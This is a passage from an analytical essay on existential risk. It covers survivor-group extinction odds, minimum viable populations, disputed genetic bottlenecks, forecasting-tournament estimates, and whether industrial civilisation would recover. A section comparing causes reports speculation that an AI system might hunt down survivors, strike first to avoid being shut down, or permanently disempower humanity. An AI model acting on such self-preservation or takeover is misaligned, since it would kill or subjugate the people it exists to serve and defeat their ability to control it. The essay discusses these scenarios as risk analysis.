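Extinction looks more likely with larger groups here only because there are fewer of them and *p* stays at 99%. But a group of a million people should be much safer than a group of a thousand. Rodriguez thought *p* could be at most 90% for a group of 10,000 and at most 80% for a group of 100,000. With *p* at 80%, the chance that all 80 groups of 100,000 die out falls from 45% to about 1 in 57 million. The result is extremely sensitive to *p*, which nobody has measured.

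The same formula shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose survivors live in groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. With 800,000 survivors, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80,000 it is 45%, and with 8,000 it is 92%. The chance rises steeply even on a logarithmic scale, and it passes 50% at about 69,000 survivors, which is inside Rodriguez's range. This threshold arises without any biological minimum, because the fewer groups there are, the less likely it is that at least one survives.

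A different *p* moves the threshold without changing its width. If each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the 50% point would be at about 6,600 survivors. For either value of *p*, the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 90% as the number of groups falls by a factor of 22. But since we don't know *p*, we don't know where the steep part is, so our estimate of the risk should rise more gradually than the true curve.

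### When the groups fail together

The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. Let *q* be the chance of a shock that kills every group. The chance of extinction is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*

With 800 groups and a *q* of 1%, this comes to about 1.03%, and the common shock accounts for 97% of it. Ten times as many groups would barely lower the risk, which can never fall below *q*. When there are only 80 groups and each is very likely to fail, the common shock hardly matters. So for large, scattered populations, the risk depends almost entirely on whether one event could reach them all.

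Rodriguez thought it was fairly reasonable to assume that scattered groups of survivors with little transport would survive or die out independently, because a drought or a poisoned well in one valley would not affect another continent. She acknowledged that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, and that survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust. She worried most about all the survivors being confined to one small area, such as part of Australia, where a single disaster or weapon could kill everyone.

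Being wrong about *p* has the same effect as a common shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that *p* is 80% and a 10% chance that it is 99.9% because we have overlooked something that would harm survivors everywhere, such as lasting infertility. With 800 groups, the first possibility adds almost nothing to the risk. In the second, the chance of extinction is about 45%, so the overall risk is about 4.5%. Putting the average *p* of 82% into the formula would give almost zero.

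This helps explain a puzzle in Rodriguez's estimates. If 800 million survivors lived in 80,000 groups of 10,000, the chance that all the groups would fail independently is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, even with *p* at 99%. Yet she put the risk in this case at 1% to 10%. Nearly all of that risk has to come from common shocks or from doubts about the whole analysis. One reader asked her to explain where the remaining risk came from. Another thought even 1% was too high, since 800 million is about as many people as lived in 1750, when farmers knew far less. The upper end of her range is hard to defend without naming a shock that could kill hundreds of millions of people who had already survived the war.

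### Why small groups are fragile

So far *p* has been a number that we can choose freely, but biology gives reasons for it to rise as a group shrinks.

Inbreeding is the best-known reason that small groups of survivors might die out. Most people carry a few gene variants that are harmful only to someone who inherits two copies. When relatives have children together, the children are more likely to inherit two, and more of them die young or are infertile. A population loses about 1/(2*Nₑ*) of its genetic variation in each generation, where *Nₑ* is the *effective population size*, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. The loss is 1% per generation if *Nₑ* is 50 and 0.1% if it is 500. The actual population is usually larger than *Nₑ*, often several times larger, because it includes children, people past childbearing age and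 others who have no children.

Chance also matters more in a small group. If a band has only five children, the chance that they are all the same sex is 1 in 16. With 20 children, it is about 1 in 500,000. A single boating accident could drown half a small band's adults or the only person who knew how to deliver a baby. Even healthy people may have no children if nobody nearby is the right age and not a close relative.

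These problems reinforce one another. A smaller group has more inbreeding, so fewer children survive, and the next generation is smaller still and more exposed to bad luck. Conservation biologists call this feedback an *extinction vortex*. It can make the fall from 100 people to 50 much faster than the fall from 1,000 to 500. Humans have some protection that most animals lack, because they can see what is happening and send people out to look for partners, but this helps only if there are other survivors to find.

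### How many people are enough?

*Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines* (Green, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a *minimum viable population* as the size at which a small, steady population has only a tolerable chance of dying out over a set number of years. Biologists choose both the tolerable risk and the period. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes and their relationships with life history traits*, for example, uses a 99% chance of lasting 100 years and also requires the population to keep more than 90% of its genetic diversity. A hundred years is dozens of generations for many fish but about four for people.

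The most widely used figures come from the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation of Eurasian Otters* explains that an effective size of 50 is supposed to prevent harmful inbreeding in the short term, while 500 preserves the ability to adapt in the long term. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook later proposed doubling both numbers, though other biologists think the original ones are sufficient. According to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, estimates of the long-term figure once ranged from 500 to 5,000 but have since settled between 500 and 1,000.

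Rodriguez used a range of 100 to 1,000 people, which a reader traced to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson and the studies he cited. These are headcounts, not effective population sizes, so even 1,000 people might fall short of the long-term standard. That gap matters less than it seems, because the long-term standard concerns adaptation over many generations, and a group growing at 1% a year would be ten times as large after about 230 years. Scattered bands would first have to meet the short-term standard.

 

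Some biologists distrust the idea of a single minimum population size. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis for Endangered Species Recovery Planning* warns that small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly alter the result. The ecologist Mark Schwartz, whose review accompanies *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, objected that such figures encourage wildlife managers to let populations fall to the lowest permitted number. His point is about policy, but it would apply equally to anyone who stocked a shelter with exactly 500 people. One death would not suddenly put the group in danger, because the risk of extinction rises gradually as a population shrinks, and biologists choose how much risk to accept when they set the minimum.

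### What past bottlenecks show

Genetic bottlenecks, periods when a population was very small, offer a partial test. Rodriguez gave the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million. On one estimate, they descend from 350 people who lived some 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews show that the Ashkenazi founder event pre-dated the 14th century* estimates a milder bottleneck, with an effective size of about 1,563 for some 20 generations, which exceeds all the usual minimums. These communities also had access to the food and tools of the much larger populations around them, so the case is evidence about the effects of inbreeding but says very little about whether a small group could survive alone.

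A far more extreme case seemed to emerge in 2023. The New York Times (2023) reported that the geneticists Hu and colleagues had found signs of a crash that wiped out 98.7% of human ancestors and left fewer than 1,280 breeding individuals for over 100,000 years. They dated its start to about 930,000 years ago. If they were right, a breeding population of roughly that size lasted for nearly 5,000 generations, which would be strong evidence that small human groups can persist.

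Other researchers soon doubted it. Hu and colleagues had used the *site frequency spectrum*, a count of how many genetic variants appear in one sampled genome, in two, in three and so on. Very different population histories can produce almost the same spectrum. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history with only a mild decline that matched the spectrum almost as well. They then simulated genetic data from that history and ran three methods on the data. Two recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal, the method Hu and colleagues had used, inferred a sharp crash that was not in the simulated history.

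Popular Archaeology reported that the signal of the crash was clear in all 10 African populations but weak in the 40 others. This is also odd, because non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should have left its mark on everyone. The fossil record is another problem. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer said that if the climate change blamed for the crash was severe worldwide, it is surprising not to see a wider gap in the fossils.

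The crash now looks more likely to be an artefact than a real event. This removes the best evidence that 1,280 breeders could last, though it does not show that they would have died out. The better-supported declines were milder. For instance, *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population throughout most of modern-human demographic history* infers that the effective size of European and Asian populations fell to 8% or 9% of its peak between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago.

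All these cases are biased toward survival because geneticists can study only populations that left descendants. A bottleneck in living people's ancestry shows that survival was possible, but it is little evidence of how often similar groups died out.

### Explorers, strangers and slow decline

The most vivid evidence that survival is hard comes from stranded explorers. Rodriguez took several cases from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. More than 100 fit, well-supplied men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for generations. The Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes and which sea ice was old enough to melt for drinking water. In Australia, the Burke and Wills expedition failed in a region where local people ate nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless prepared correctly.

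Rodriguez replied that survivors would include farmers and would have knives, lighters and books. She searched a popular survival handbook for the facts the explorers had lacked and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. Her point about farmers is stronger, since reading about seal hunting is very different from doing it. But farmers' knowledge is local too, and a sudden cooling would leave many of them with the wrong crops. One reader noted that the crops best able to grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter are mostly planted far from there.

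The grace period may also be less helpful than it sounds. Another reader feared that people who lived by scavenging would fight over a shrinking stock of goods instead of learning to make new ones. A third said that petrol goes bad after three to six months, not the five years Rodriguez had allowed, so drivers would have much less time to find other groups.

Those groups might not want to meet. Rodriguez considered this one of her main uncertainties, because people who had lived through a plague or a war might avoid strangers for years. She doubted that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation, given the advantages of trade and shared work. That seems right, but contact can spread disease. Isolation keeps one disease from killing every group, though it also keeps small bands from finding partners.

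Her time limit is a more serious restriction. If a group has a 20% chance of dying out in each generation and never grows, its chance of dying out within ten generations is 89%. A population of 80,000 that shrank by a tenth each generation would still look healthy after 25 years and would take about a thousand years to fall to 1,000 people. Rodriguez's figures leave out both cases and any later war among the survivors, so they estimate only part of *E*. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), she mentioned another scenario she had considered since the study, in which climate damage lasts for thousands of years.

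### Evidence that would help

Rodriguez suggested sending untrained people out with a survival guide and basic camping supplies, and running a war game in which experts play officials and power-station operators during a collapse. Both would be cheap, and the first might quickly show whether the grace period is long enough, but neither would measure how often a whole community dies out.

Historical records of isolated communities could do that, provided that researchers counted the failures as carefully as the successes. Pitcairn Island has had both. Polynesian settlers lived there for centuries but had gone by the time Europeans arrived. The *Bounty* mutineers' party of fewer than 30 people landed in 1790, and their descendants live there today. A few hundred such histories, sorted by community size, climate and distance from neighbours, would give a rough value of *p* and show how quickly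 it rises as groups shrink. Well-dated fossils from around 900,000 years ago would help settle whether our ancestors lived through a population crash as severe as the one Hu and colleagues described.

Island histories cannot be used to estimate *q*, the chance that one shock reaches every group, because the rest of the world was still populated when each settlement failed. That chance depends on what killed everyone else and whether it is still spreading.

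## Does the cause of the deaths matter more than their number?

Two catastrophes could leave the same number of people alive in very different circumstances. The survivors of a nuclear war might have to farm in the cold, but the explosions would be over. The survivors of a pandemic might still be able to catch the disease. If an AI system had killed billions of people deliberately, it might try to kill the survivors too.

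In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with good track records gave forecasts implying that an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. We can't infer from this that the survivors of an AI catastrophe would be in ten times as much danger, because the forecasts combine two different questions.

### How selection can look like danger to survivors

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of extinction after some hazard has killed at least a tenth of humanity. Her answer depends on how many people she expects the hazard to kill in such cases, and on the prospects she sees for each possible number of survivors. If *n* is the number of survivors, then

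P(extinction | catastrophe) = Σ P(*n* | catastrophe) × P(extinction | *n*)

where the sum covers every possible *n*, including zero. The first factor describes how deadly the hazard is. Only the second describes what happens to the people who live through it.

An invented example shows how large an effect the first factor can have alone. Suppose that, whatever the cause, 4 billion survivors have a 0.01% chance of dying out and 800,000 survivors have a 20% chance. Hazard A kills half of humanity in 99 catastrophes out of 100, and 99.99% in the other one. Hazard B kills half of humanity in four catastrophes out of five, and everyone in the fifth. A catastrophe from A then ends in extinction about 0.2% of the time, and one from B about 20% of the time. B looks nearly a hundred times as dangerous because it more often leaves no survivors, even though any survivors are no worse off than A's. This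 is a selection effect, since the condition "at least a tenth of humanity has died" covers mostly survivable events for A but many unsurvivable ones for B.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 *superforecasters*, who had done well at predicting events a year or two ahead, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant subjects. Nobody could check the long-run forecasts until 2100, so for those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

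In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that a cause killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The totals for experts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the nuclear figures from a later post by the Institute, and the rest from a post by Rose Hadshar and the Institute. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe.

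| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
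| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural events | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |

An extinction would nearly always count as a catastrophe first, so the last column is roughly the chance that each kind of catastrophe ends in extinction. The figure is approximate because dividing one median by another does not give the ratio a typical forecaster believes.

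Selection probably explains much of the pattern. Natural events other than disease, such as asteroid impacts, have a higher ratio than nuclear war, probably because few of them can kill 800 million people in five years, and those that can are often large enough to threaten everyone. Worse conditions for survivors are a less likely explanation, since dust or smoke could darken the sky after either an impact or a war.

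The ratios also grow with the forecasting period. For AI, the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. For nuclear weapons, the figures are 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.9%. It is hard to see why a given number of survivors would become so much more fragile over the century. The forecasters may instead have expected later weapons and AI systems to reach more people. (Part of the rise could be an artefact, because a population that is slowly dying out may not have finished doing so before an early deadline.)

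The medians don't fit together very well, either. The superforecasters' figures for separate causes add up to 8.0% for catastrophe, close to their total of 9.05%, but only 0.47% for extinction, less than half of their total of 1%. Medians of lopsided forecasts need not add up, but taken at face value, these figures would mean that most of the extinction risk came from causes outside the table.

### Metaculus and near-extinction

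*By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) is the first question in the Ragnarök series, a set of linked questions on the public forecasting website Metaculus. The series again defines a catastrophe as a loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years. It also defines near-extinction as a population fall of at least 95% within 25 years. That could leave 400 million people, 80,000 times the tournament's cut-off.

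Forecasts of whether a catastrophe would become a near-extinction differ greatly by cause. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) showed a 5% chance for a nuclear catastrophe. For a climate catastrophe, the figure in August 2025 was 1%. The site's September 2023 forecasts imply about 5% for engineered pathogens. On an undated copy of Tamay's nanotechnology question in the series, 77 forecasters gave 47%.

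The number for AI has changed a lot. In October 2024, Tamay's AI question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* stood at 68%, with 226 forecasters. By December, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 45%, with 241 forecasters and a displayed range from 13% to 86%. By August 2025 the figure was 22%. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime, so the forecasters had learned nothing directly about how one would end. Even the lowest figure is more than four times the nuclear one, but its exact size deserves little trust.

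Grilo's 2022 estimates show how much of such a gap selection could produce. He took the chances of 10% and 95% losses from Metaculus and joined them with straight lines to get the chances of losses of other sizes. He then applied probabilities of extinction based on Rodriguez's ranges, adjusted for whether he expected each cause to damage infrastructure, the climate or both. He estimated the chance of extinction from catastrophes this century at 2.84% for AI, 0.30% for nuclear war and 0.22% for synthetic biology. Dividing his figures by one another gives the following.

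| Cause | Share of catastrophes that kill over 95% | Extinction if over 10% die | Extinction if over 95% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 75% | 29% | 39% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 2.6% | 43% |
| Synthetic biology | 9% | 2.3% | 25% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1% | 0.7% | 37% |

Grilo estimates that among catastrophes that kill over 10% of people, AI is eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but among those that kill over 95%, nuclear war is slightly more likely to do so. The gap disappears because his method assumes that the cause affects survivors only through damage to infrastructure and the climate, which excludes an AI system that pursues them. His results therefore don't show whether pursuit matters, though they do show that an elevenfold ratio can arise without it.

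The estimates in the last column are probably much too high. Grilo assumed that death tolls above 95% were spread evenly between 95% and 100%, so half of these catastrophes leave over 200 million people alive. If catastrophes in this range damage both infrastructure and the climate, he gives them an average 55% chance of causing extinction. Rodriguez estimated only a 10% to 30% chance of extinction with 800,000 survivors in similar conditions.

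Another pair of forecasts supports the same conclusion. *Is it so much to ask*, which appeared after the tournament's results, reports a Metaculus forecast of 0.3% for extinction by 2100 and an implied probability of 3.66%, from the Ragnarök series, for a population loss of over 95%. (A different way of combining the forecasts gave 12.16%.) Dividing 0.3% by 3.66% suggests that about one such loss in twelve would end in extinction. This figure is crude because different people answered the two questions, but the two forecasts do not contradict each other.

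### What would still threaten the survivors?

The formula for scattered groups, *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*, helps here if *n* now stands for the number of groups. The cause of the catastrophe mainly affects *q*, the chance of a shock that kills every group, while the death toll determines how many groups there are. Suppose each group has a 99% chance of dying out by itself. With 800 groups, raising *q* from 1% to 30% raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 30%. With only eight groups, the same change raises it from 92% to 95%. So the cause matters more when many groups survive, and the number matters more when few do. (The cause can also change *p*, for instance by ruining harvests, but then each group still has some separate chance of surviving.)

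Nuclear war could cause a worldwide shock through nuclear winter, but scientists disagree about how bad this would be. In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues predicted milder effects because they expected fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. But even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people, far above the range in which Rodriguez thought extinction became likely.

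The nuclear experts in the tournament rated a catastrophe twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Participants who doubted extinction pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that probably nobody would target isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. The cold of a nuclear winter could still reach these places, though it would affect them unevenly.

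A pandemic has fewer chances to spread as people die or hide, and an island that closes its harbour in time may escape altogether. Isolation gives much less protection against a permanent change in the environment. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but even these left survivors. Williams, in a post on the tournament's biological results, reports one team's point that many of the worst past epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure. Now that the world is so connected, only a new human pathogen could strike unexposed populations on a large scale. An engineered disease might be worse than any natural one, especially if it spread widely before anyone fell ill. A pathogen that persisted in animals or soil could also kill people who had waited out the first wave.

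An AI system could differ from both because it might adapt to what the survivors did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants may have given AI the highest risk of extinction because it "can deliberately hunt down survivors". If an AI could do this, hiding would help much less, and a thousand separate groups might all face the same threat.

Some participants doubted this. According to Hadshar, they argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others thought an AI system might strike first to avoid being shut down, or might not need to pursue anyone, because it could use up resources that people need to live or cool the planet to suit itself. The cooling would be like a permanent nuclear winter and would reach people in remote places too.

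Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a claim that extinction could happen has to explain more than an extreme disaster. It must show how the harm would spread, why people could not stop it, and why dispersed populations would then fail to survive or adapt. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the others, and they give no probability for the whole sequence. They also note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it. This is a good reason to think the cause still matters after the deaths. An AI system that had defeated those institutions would leave survivors without much of what they needed to recover, whereas a pandemic might leave the infrastructure intact.

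### When the death toll is a poor guide

Human extinction and the end of technological civilisation are different events, and AI is the hazard most likely to cause the first without the second. If a disease killed everyone, nobody would be left to run the power stations. An AI system that killed everyone would probably keep them running, since it would need electricity itself. MacAskill expects that such a system would then spread beyond Earth.

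How much this reduces the loss depends on how valuable the machines' civilisation would be. If it were worth a tenth as much as the future humans would have had, the loss from extinction by AI would be 90% of a unit instead of a whole one. If it were full of suffering, the loss would be more than one unit. These possibilities have no close counterpart in a nuclear war.

AI could also do lasting harm without killing many people. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse and from *permanent human disempowerment*, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way of regaining it. People could gradually lose that influence by handing over more and more important decisions, even if nobody died and they remained prosperous. Knowing who or what controlled the world afterwards would therefore be more useful for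 judging the long-term harm of an AI catastrophe than knowing how many people died.

### How far can we trust the forecasts?

Only about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered the tournament's questions, and seven biology experts completed the final survey on pathogens. The biology experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by an engineered pathogen was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' median. Williams warns that these experts are unlikely to represent their field, because the organisers recruited partly among people already interested in existential risk. The organisers also kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament, for fear that discussion would spread dangerous ideas, so nobody had to write down reasons for their forecasts.

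Even the superforecasters' figures varied a great deal. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the surveys at the start and end of the tournament, while their estimates of catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk therefore fell several-fold in a few months. For AI, Hadshar gives a ratio of 18% for superforecasters overall, but about 5% for the fifth of them who were best at predicting other people's answers.

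Wording may matter even more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that, in a parallel survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee replied that superforecasters and experts would probably be less affected. The commenter answered that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the results a great deal. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters, depending on the question, gave extinction a probability of exactly zero.

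*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views during four months of debate. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. This is a reason to treat their 2022 AI forecasts as out of date. It is much weaker evidence about the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk, since faster progress could raise both.

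### Separating cause from size

The tournament covered only two levels, more than 7 billion survivors and fewer than 5,000, which differ by a factor of about a million. A better survey would fix the number of survivors and vary the cause. One question might be, "Five years after a nuclear war, 8 million people are alive. What is the chance that no humans are alive 200 years later?" The same forecasters would then answer for a pandemic and an AI catastrophe, and repeat all three questions with 800 million and 80,000 survivors. If their answers changed much more with the number than with the cause, the high ratio for AI would mostly be a selection effect.

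One set of forecasting questions partly separates the cause of the deaths from their number by fixing the event and letting the death toll vary. In October 2024, Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct* showed a 4% chance of extinction within 50 years of such a war. Related questions gave a 57% chance that the war would kill more than 4 billion people within ten years, and a 37% chance that fewer than 400 million people would be alive after fifty years. Dividing 4% by 37% gives about an 11% chance of extinction if the population falls that low. Only 57 people had answered the extinction question.

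If the survey fixes the number of survivors at 8 million five years after an AI catastrophe, forecasters may infer that the system has stopped killing or can't reach them. The survey should therefore state whether the hazard is still active, where the survivors live and what still works. It should also ask about permanent collapse. For a later study of AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a collapse as "unrecoverable" if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years, according to a forum comment by Jhrosenberg. Fifty million farmers who never regained industry would probably meet the first condition, but only if they lasted a million years. Forecasters could more easily judge whether industry would return within 1,000 years.

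Forecasters should separately estimate how likely each cause is to leave each number of survivors. Multiplying the two sets of answers would give an indirect forecast of extinction to compare with their direct one. The comparison would show which forecasters contradict themselves, though not who is right, and it could be made without waiting until 2100.

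## Would industrial society fail, and would it return?

Humanity might avoid extinction but permanently lose industry. In the formula for expected loss, *C* is the probability of this. This outcome requires industry to stop everywhere and never return.

Industry could stop after far too few deaths to threaten extinction, and it might stop before many people had died. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics* describes David Denkenberger's work on events that could cut off electricity, including an extreme solar storm, a large cyber attack, and a pandemic that makes people too frightened to go to work in critical industries. A solar storm would kill almost nobody directly. Most of the deaths would result from the collapse, as water, food and heating ran short.

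### How failures could spread

A power station needs fuel, spare parts, treated water, trained staff and a way to pay for them. The mines and refineries that supply its fuel need electricity, and so do the pumps that supply its water. Firms keep small stocks because large ones are expensive, so a missed delivery soon stops work elsewhere. A supplier who doubts that a customer can pay may also refuse to ship goods that are in stock.

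Suppose a factory needs 20 different inputs, and each has a 95% chance of arriving. If the deliveries succeed or fail independently, all 20 arrive only 36% of the time. A second, independent supplier for every input raises that to 95%. Staff shortages can also stop production abruptly. A plant that needs 80 of its 100 workers will nearly always run if each has a 10% chance of being absent, but almost never if each has a 30% chance.

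These thresholds are real, but each applies to a single plant. An economy has many plants, which would stop at different points, and governments can move workers, ration power and close less important businesses to keep food moving. During the 2020 lockdowns, many people stopped working, but most of those who ran farms, power stations and lorries carried on. The whole economy would have a sharp threshold only if failures spread faster than people could find substitutes.

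Some researchers think the way these systems depend on one another is itself a danger. Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity may inevitably make societies fragile. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, also look for part of the danger in the global system. Past collapses give this idea some support. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, finds that historians often blame a drought, an invasion or an epidemic without explaining why the society, which had usually survived several of those before, could no longer cope.

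Roman prefers theories like that of the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who thinks societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and institutions, which all take resources to maintain and bring smaller and smaller benefits. Eventually maintaining them uses almost all of a society's resources, and a shock it would once have survived destroys it. If he is right, no fixed percentage of deaths would cause collapse, because a society becomes easier to destroy as it ages. One of his examples is that the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers in 1958 as in 1946 to produce the same number of patent applications. That is good evidence that invention was requiring more researchers, but weak evidence about whether engineers could keep existing power stations running after a disaster.

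### The 40% claim

Few people have estimated how large a loss would stop the world economy. An expert told Rodriguez that some resilience specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40% or more of people have died or are not working, in which case money might lose its value and international trade might cease. She could not find a written source for the claim, so it is hearsay until someone produces the reasoning behind it. The 40% presumably refers to workers rather than to everyone, since more than half of the world's population, including children and pensioners, already has no job.

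Rodriguez doubted that civilisation would collapse at this point, even if the economy did. Even in her scenario with 4 billion survivors and undamaged infrastructure, she found it hard to believe that power, water and food supplies would fail everywhere. Some regions would suffer less than others. Most of the experts she consulted thought critical systems might fail temporarily in some regions but were extremely unlikely to fail everywhere at once. But Lewis Dartnell, whose book on rebuilding she relied on, and several academics in a Princeton research group on systemic risk thought collapse was likely at a loss of 50% or even less.

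Part of this disagreement may come from definitions. Rodriguez counted an event as a collapse only if nearly all critical systems worldwide failed together for more than six months. If every continent except North America lost its power, water and food systems, she would not count that as a collapse, though many people would. Her strict definition is more useful for judging long-term prospects, because a large industrial economy that still worked could send machines and teachers to everyone else. The pessimists may well be right that trade and finance would fail at a loss of around half, but it is much harder to believe that every region would then lose its industry.

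### What past losses show

History offers a few cases of very heavy losses, though none in which the whole world lost most of its people.

| Event | Estimated share killed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | A quarter to a half of Europeans; between 10% and 45% of the world | Europe's population recovered in about two centuries, and its economy and technology went on developing |
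| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas after 1492 | About 90% of indigenous people; perhaps a tenth of the world | The Aztec and Inca states fell, and Europeans took over much of the land |
| First World War | No more than about 4% of the world | Four empires fell, but industry kept running |
| Second World War | No more than about 4% of the world | West Germany and Japan were producing more than before the war by the mid-1950s |

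Estimates of the Black Death's global toll vary widely because records outside Europe are poor. A Happier World, a video channel that has summarised MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), puts the loss at around a tenth of the world's population, while the range Beckstead used starts at 17%. The European figures are firmer, and Europe's experience shows that a society can lose a third of its people and keep its technology.

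In the Americas the loss was far greater, but the survivors never had a chance to rebuild alone. They faced invaders with guns and horses, who forced many of them to work. This shows how vulnerable a shattered population is to a stronger neighbour. After a worldwide catastrophe there might be no such neighbour, either to exploit the survivors or to help them.

The Black Death may be a poor guide to how a modern economy would cope with losing half its people. In pre-industrial societies, between 50% and 80% of people worked in farming. A village that lost half its people in 1350 still had its fields, its ploughs and people who knew how to use them, and it needed only half as much food. Most people in a rich country today depend on a small number of farmers, who need diesel, fertiliser and spare parts from distant factories. The world wars are better evidence about industrial economies, but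 they killed far less than half the population, and the defeated countries could buy food and machinery from abroad. Hiroshima, one of the cases in A Happier World's summary, could also get outside help, from the rest of Japan. Some trains and water pumps were working there within days, even though the atomic bomb had killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings.

Much older evidence is mildly encouraging. Jehn (2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to trace human populations over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered frequent declines recovered faster, and Jehn infers that modern civilisation, which has little experience of such declines, might recover more slowly. But populations that recovered badly could have disappeared after their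 first decline, which may partly explain why those with many declines recovered faster.

### The case for recovery

MacAskill thinks that civilisation would probably recover even if 99% of people died. As A Happier World explains his argument, the remaining 80 million would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have surviving machines, tools and buildings to use or take apart. Libraries would hold most of what humanity has learned, and some survivors would be engineers, chemists or farmers. Returning to today's level might still take centuries.

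Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, reached a similar conclusion in his chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk". In a reply to the video, he summarised it by saying that extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world.

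In a rough draft on technological stagnation, Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it in 2022 with a warning that parts were probably wrong. To be cautious, she assumed that survivors had fallen back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return within years if the climate was suitable, because people invented it independently in several regions soon after the last ice age. She assumed that if history ran again, getting from farming to industry would take 10,000 years on average. She then estimated how much faster or slower the survivors would industrialise because of what the old civilisation had left behind.

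| What would change the pace | Rodriguez's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Leftover buildings, tools and scrap, set against depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All together | About 3 to 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives a recovery time of between about 100 and 3,700 years. In her pessimistic version, the British industrial revolution was lucky and the average wait is 90,000 years, so recovery takes between 1,000 and 33,000 years.

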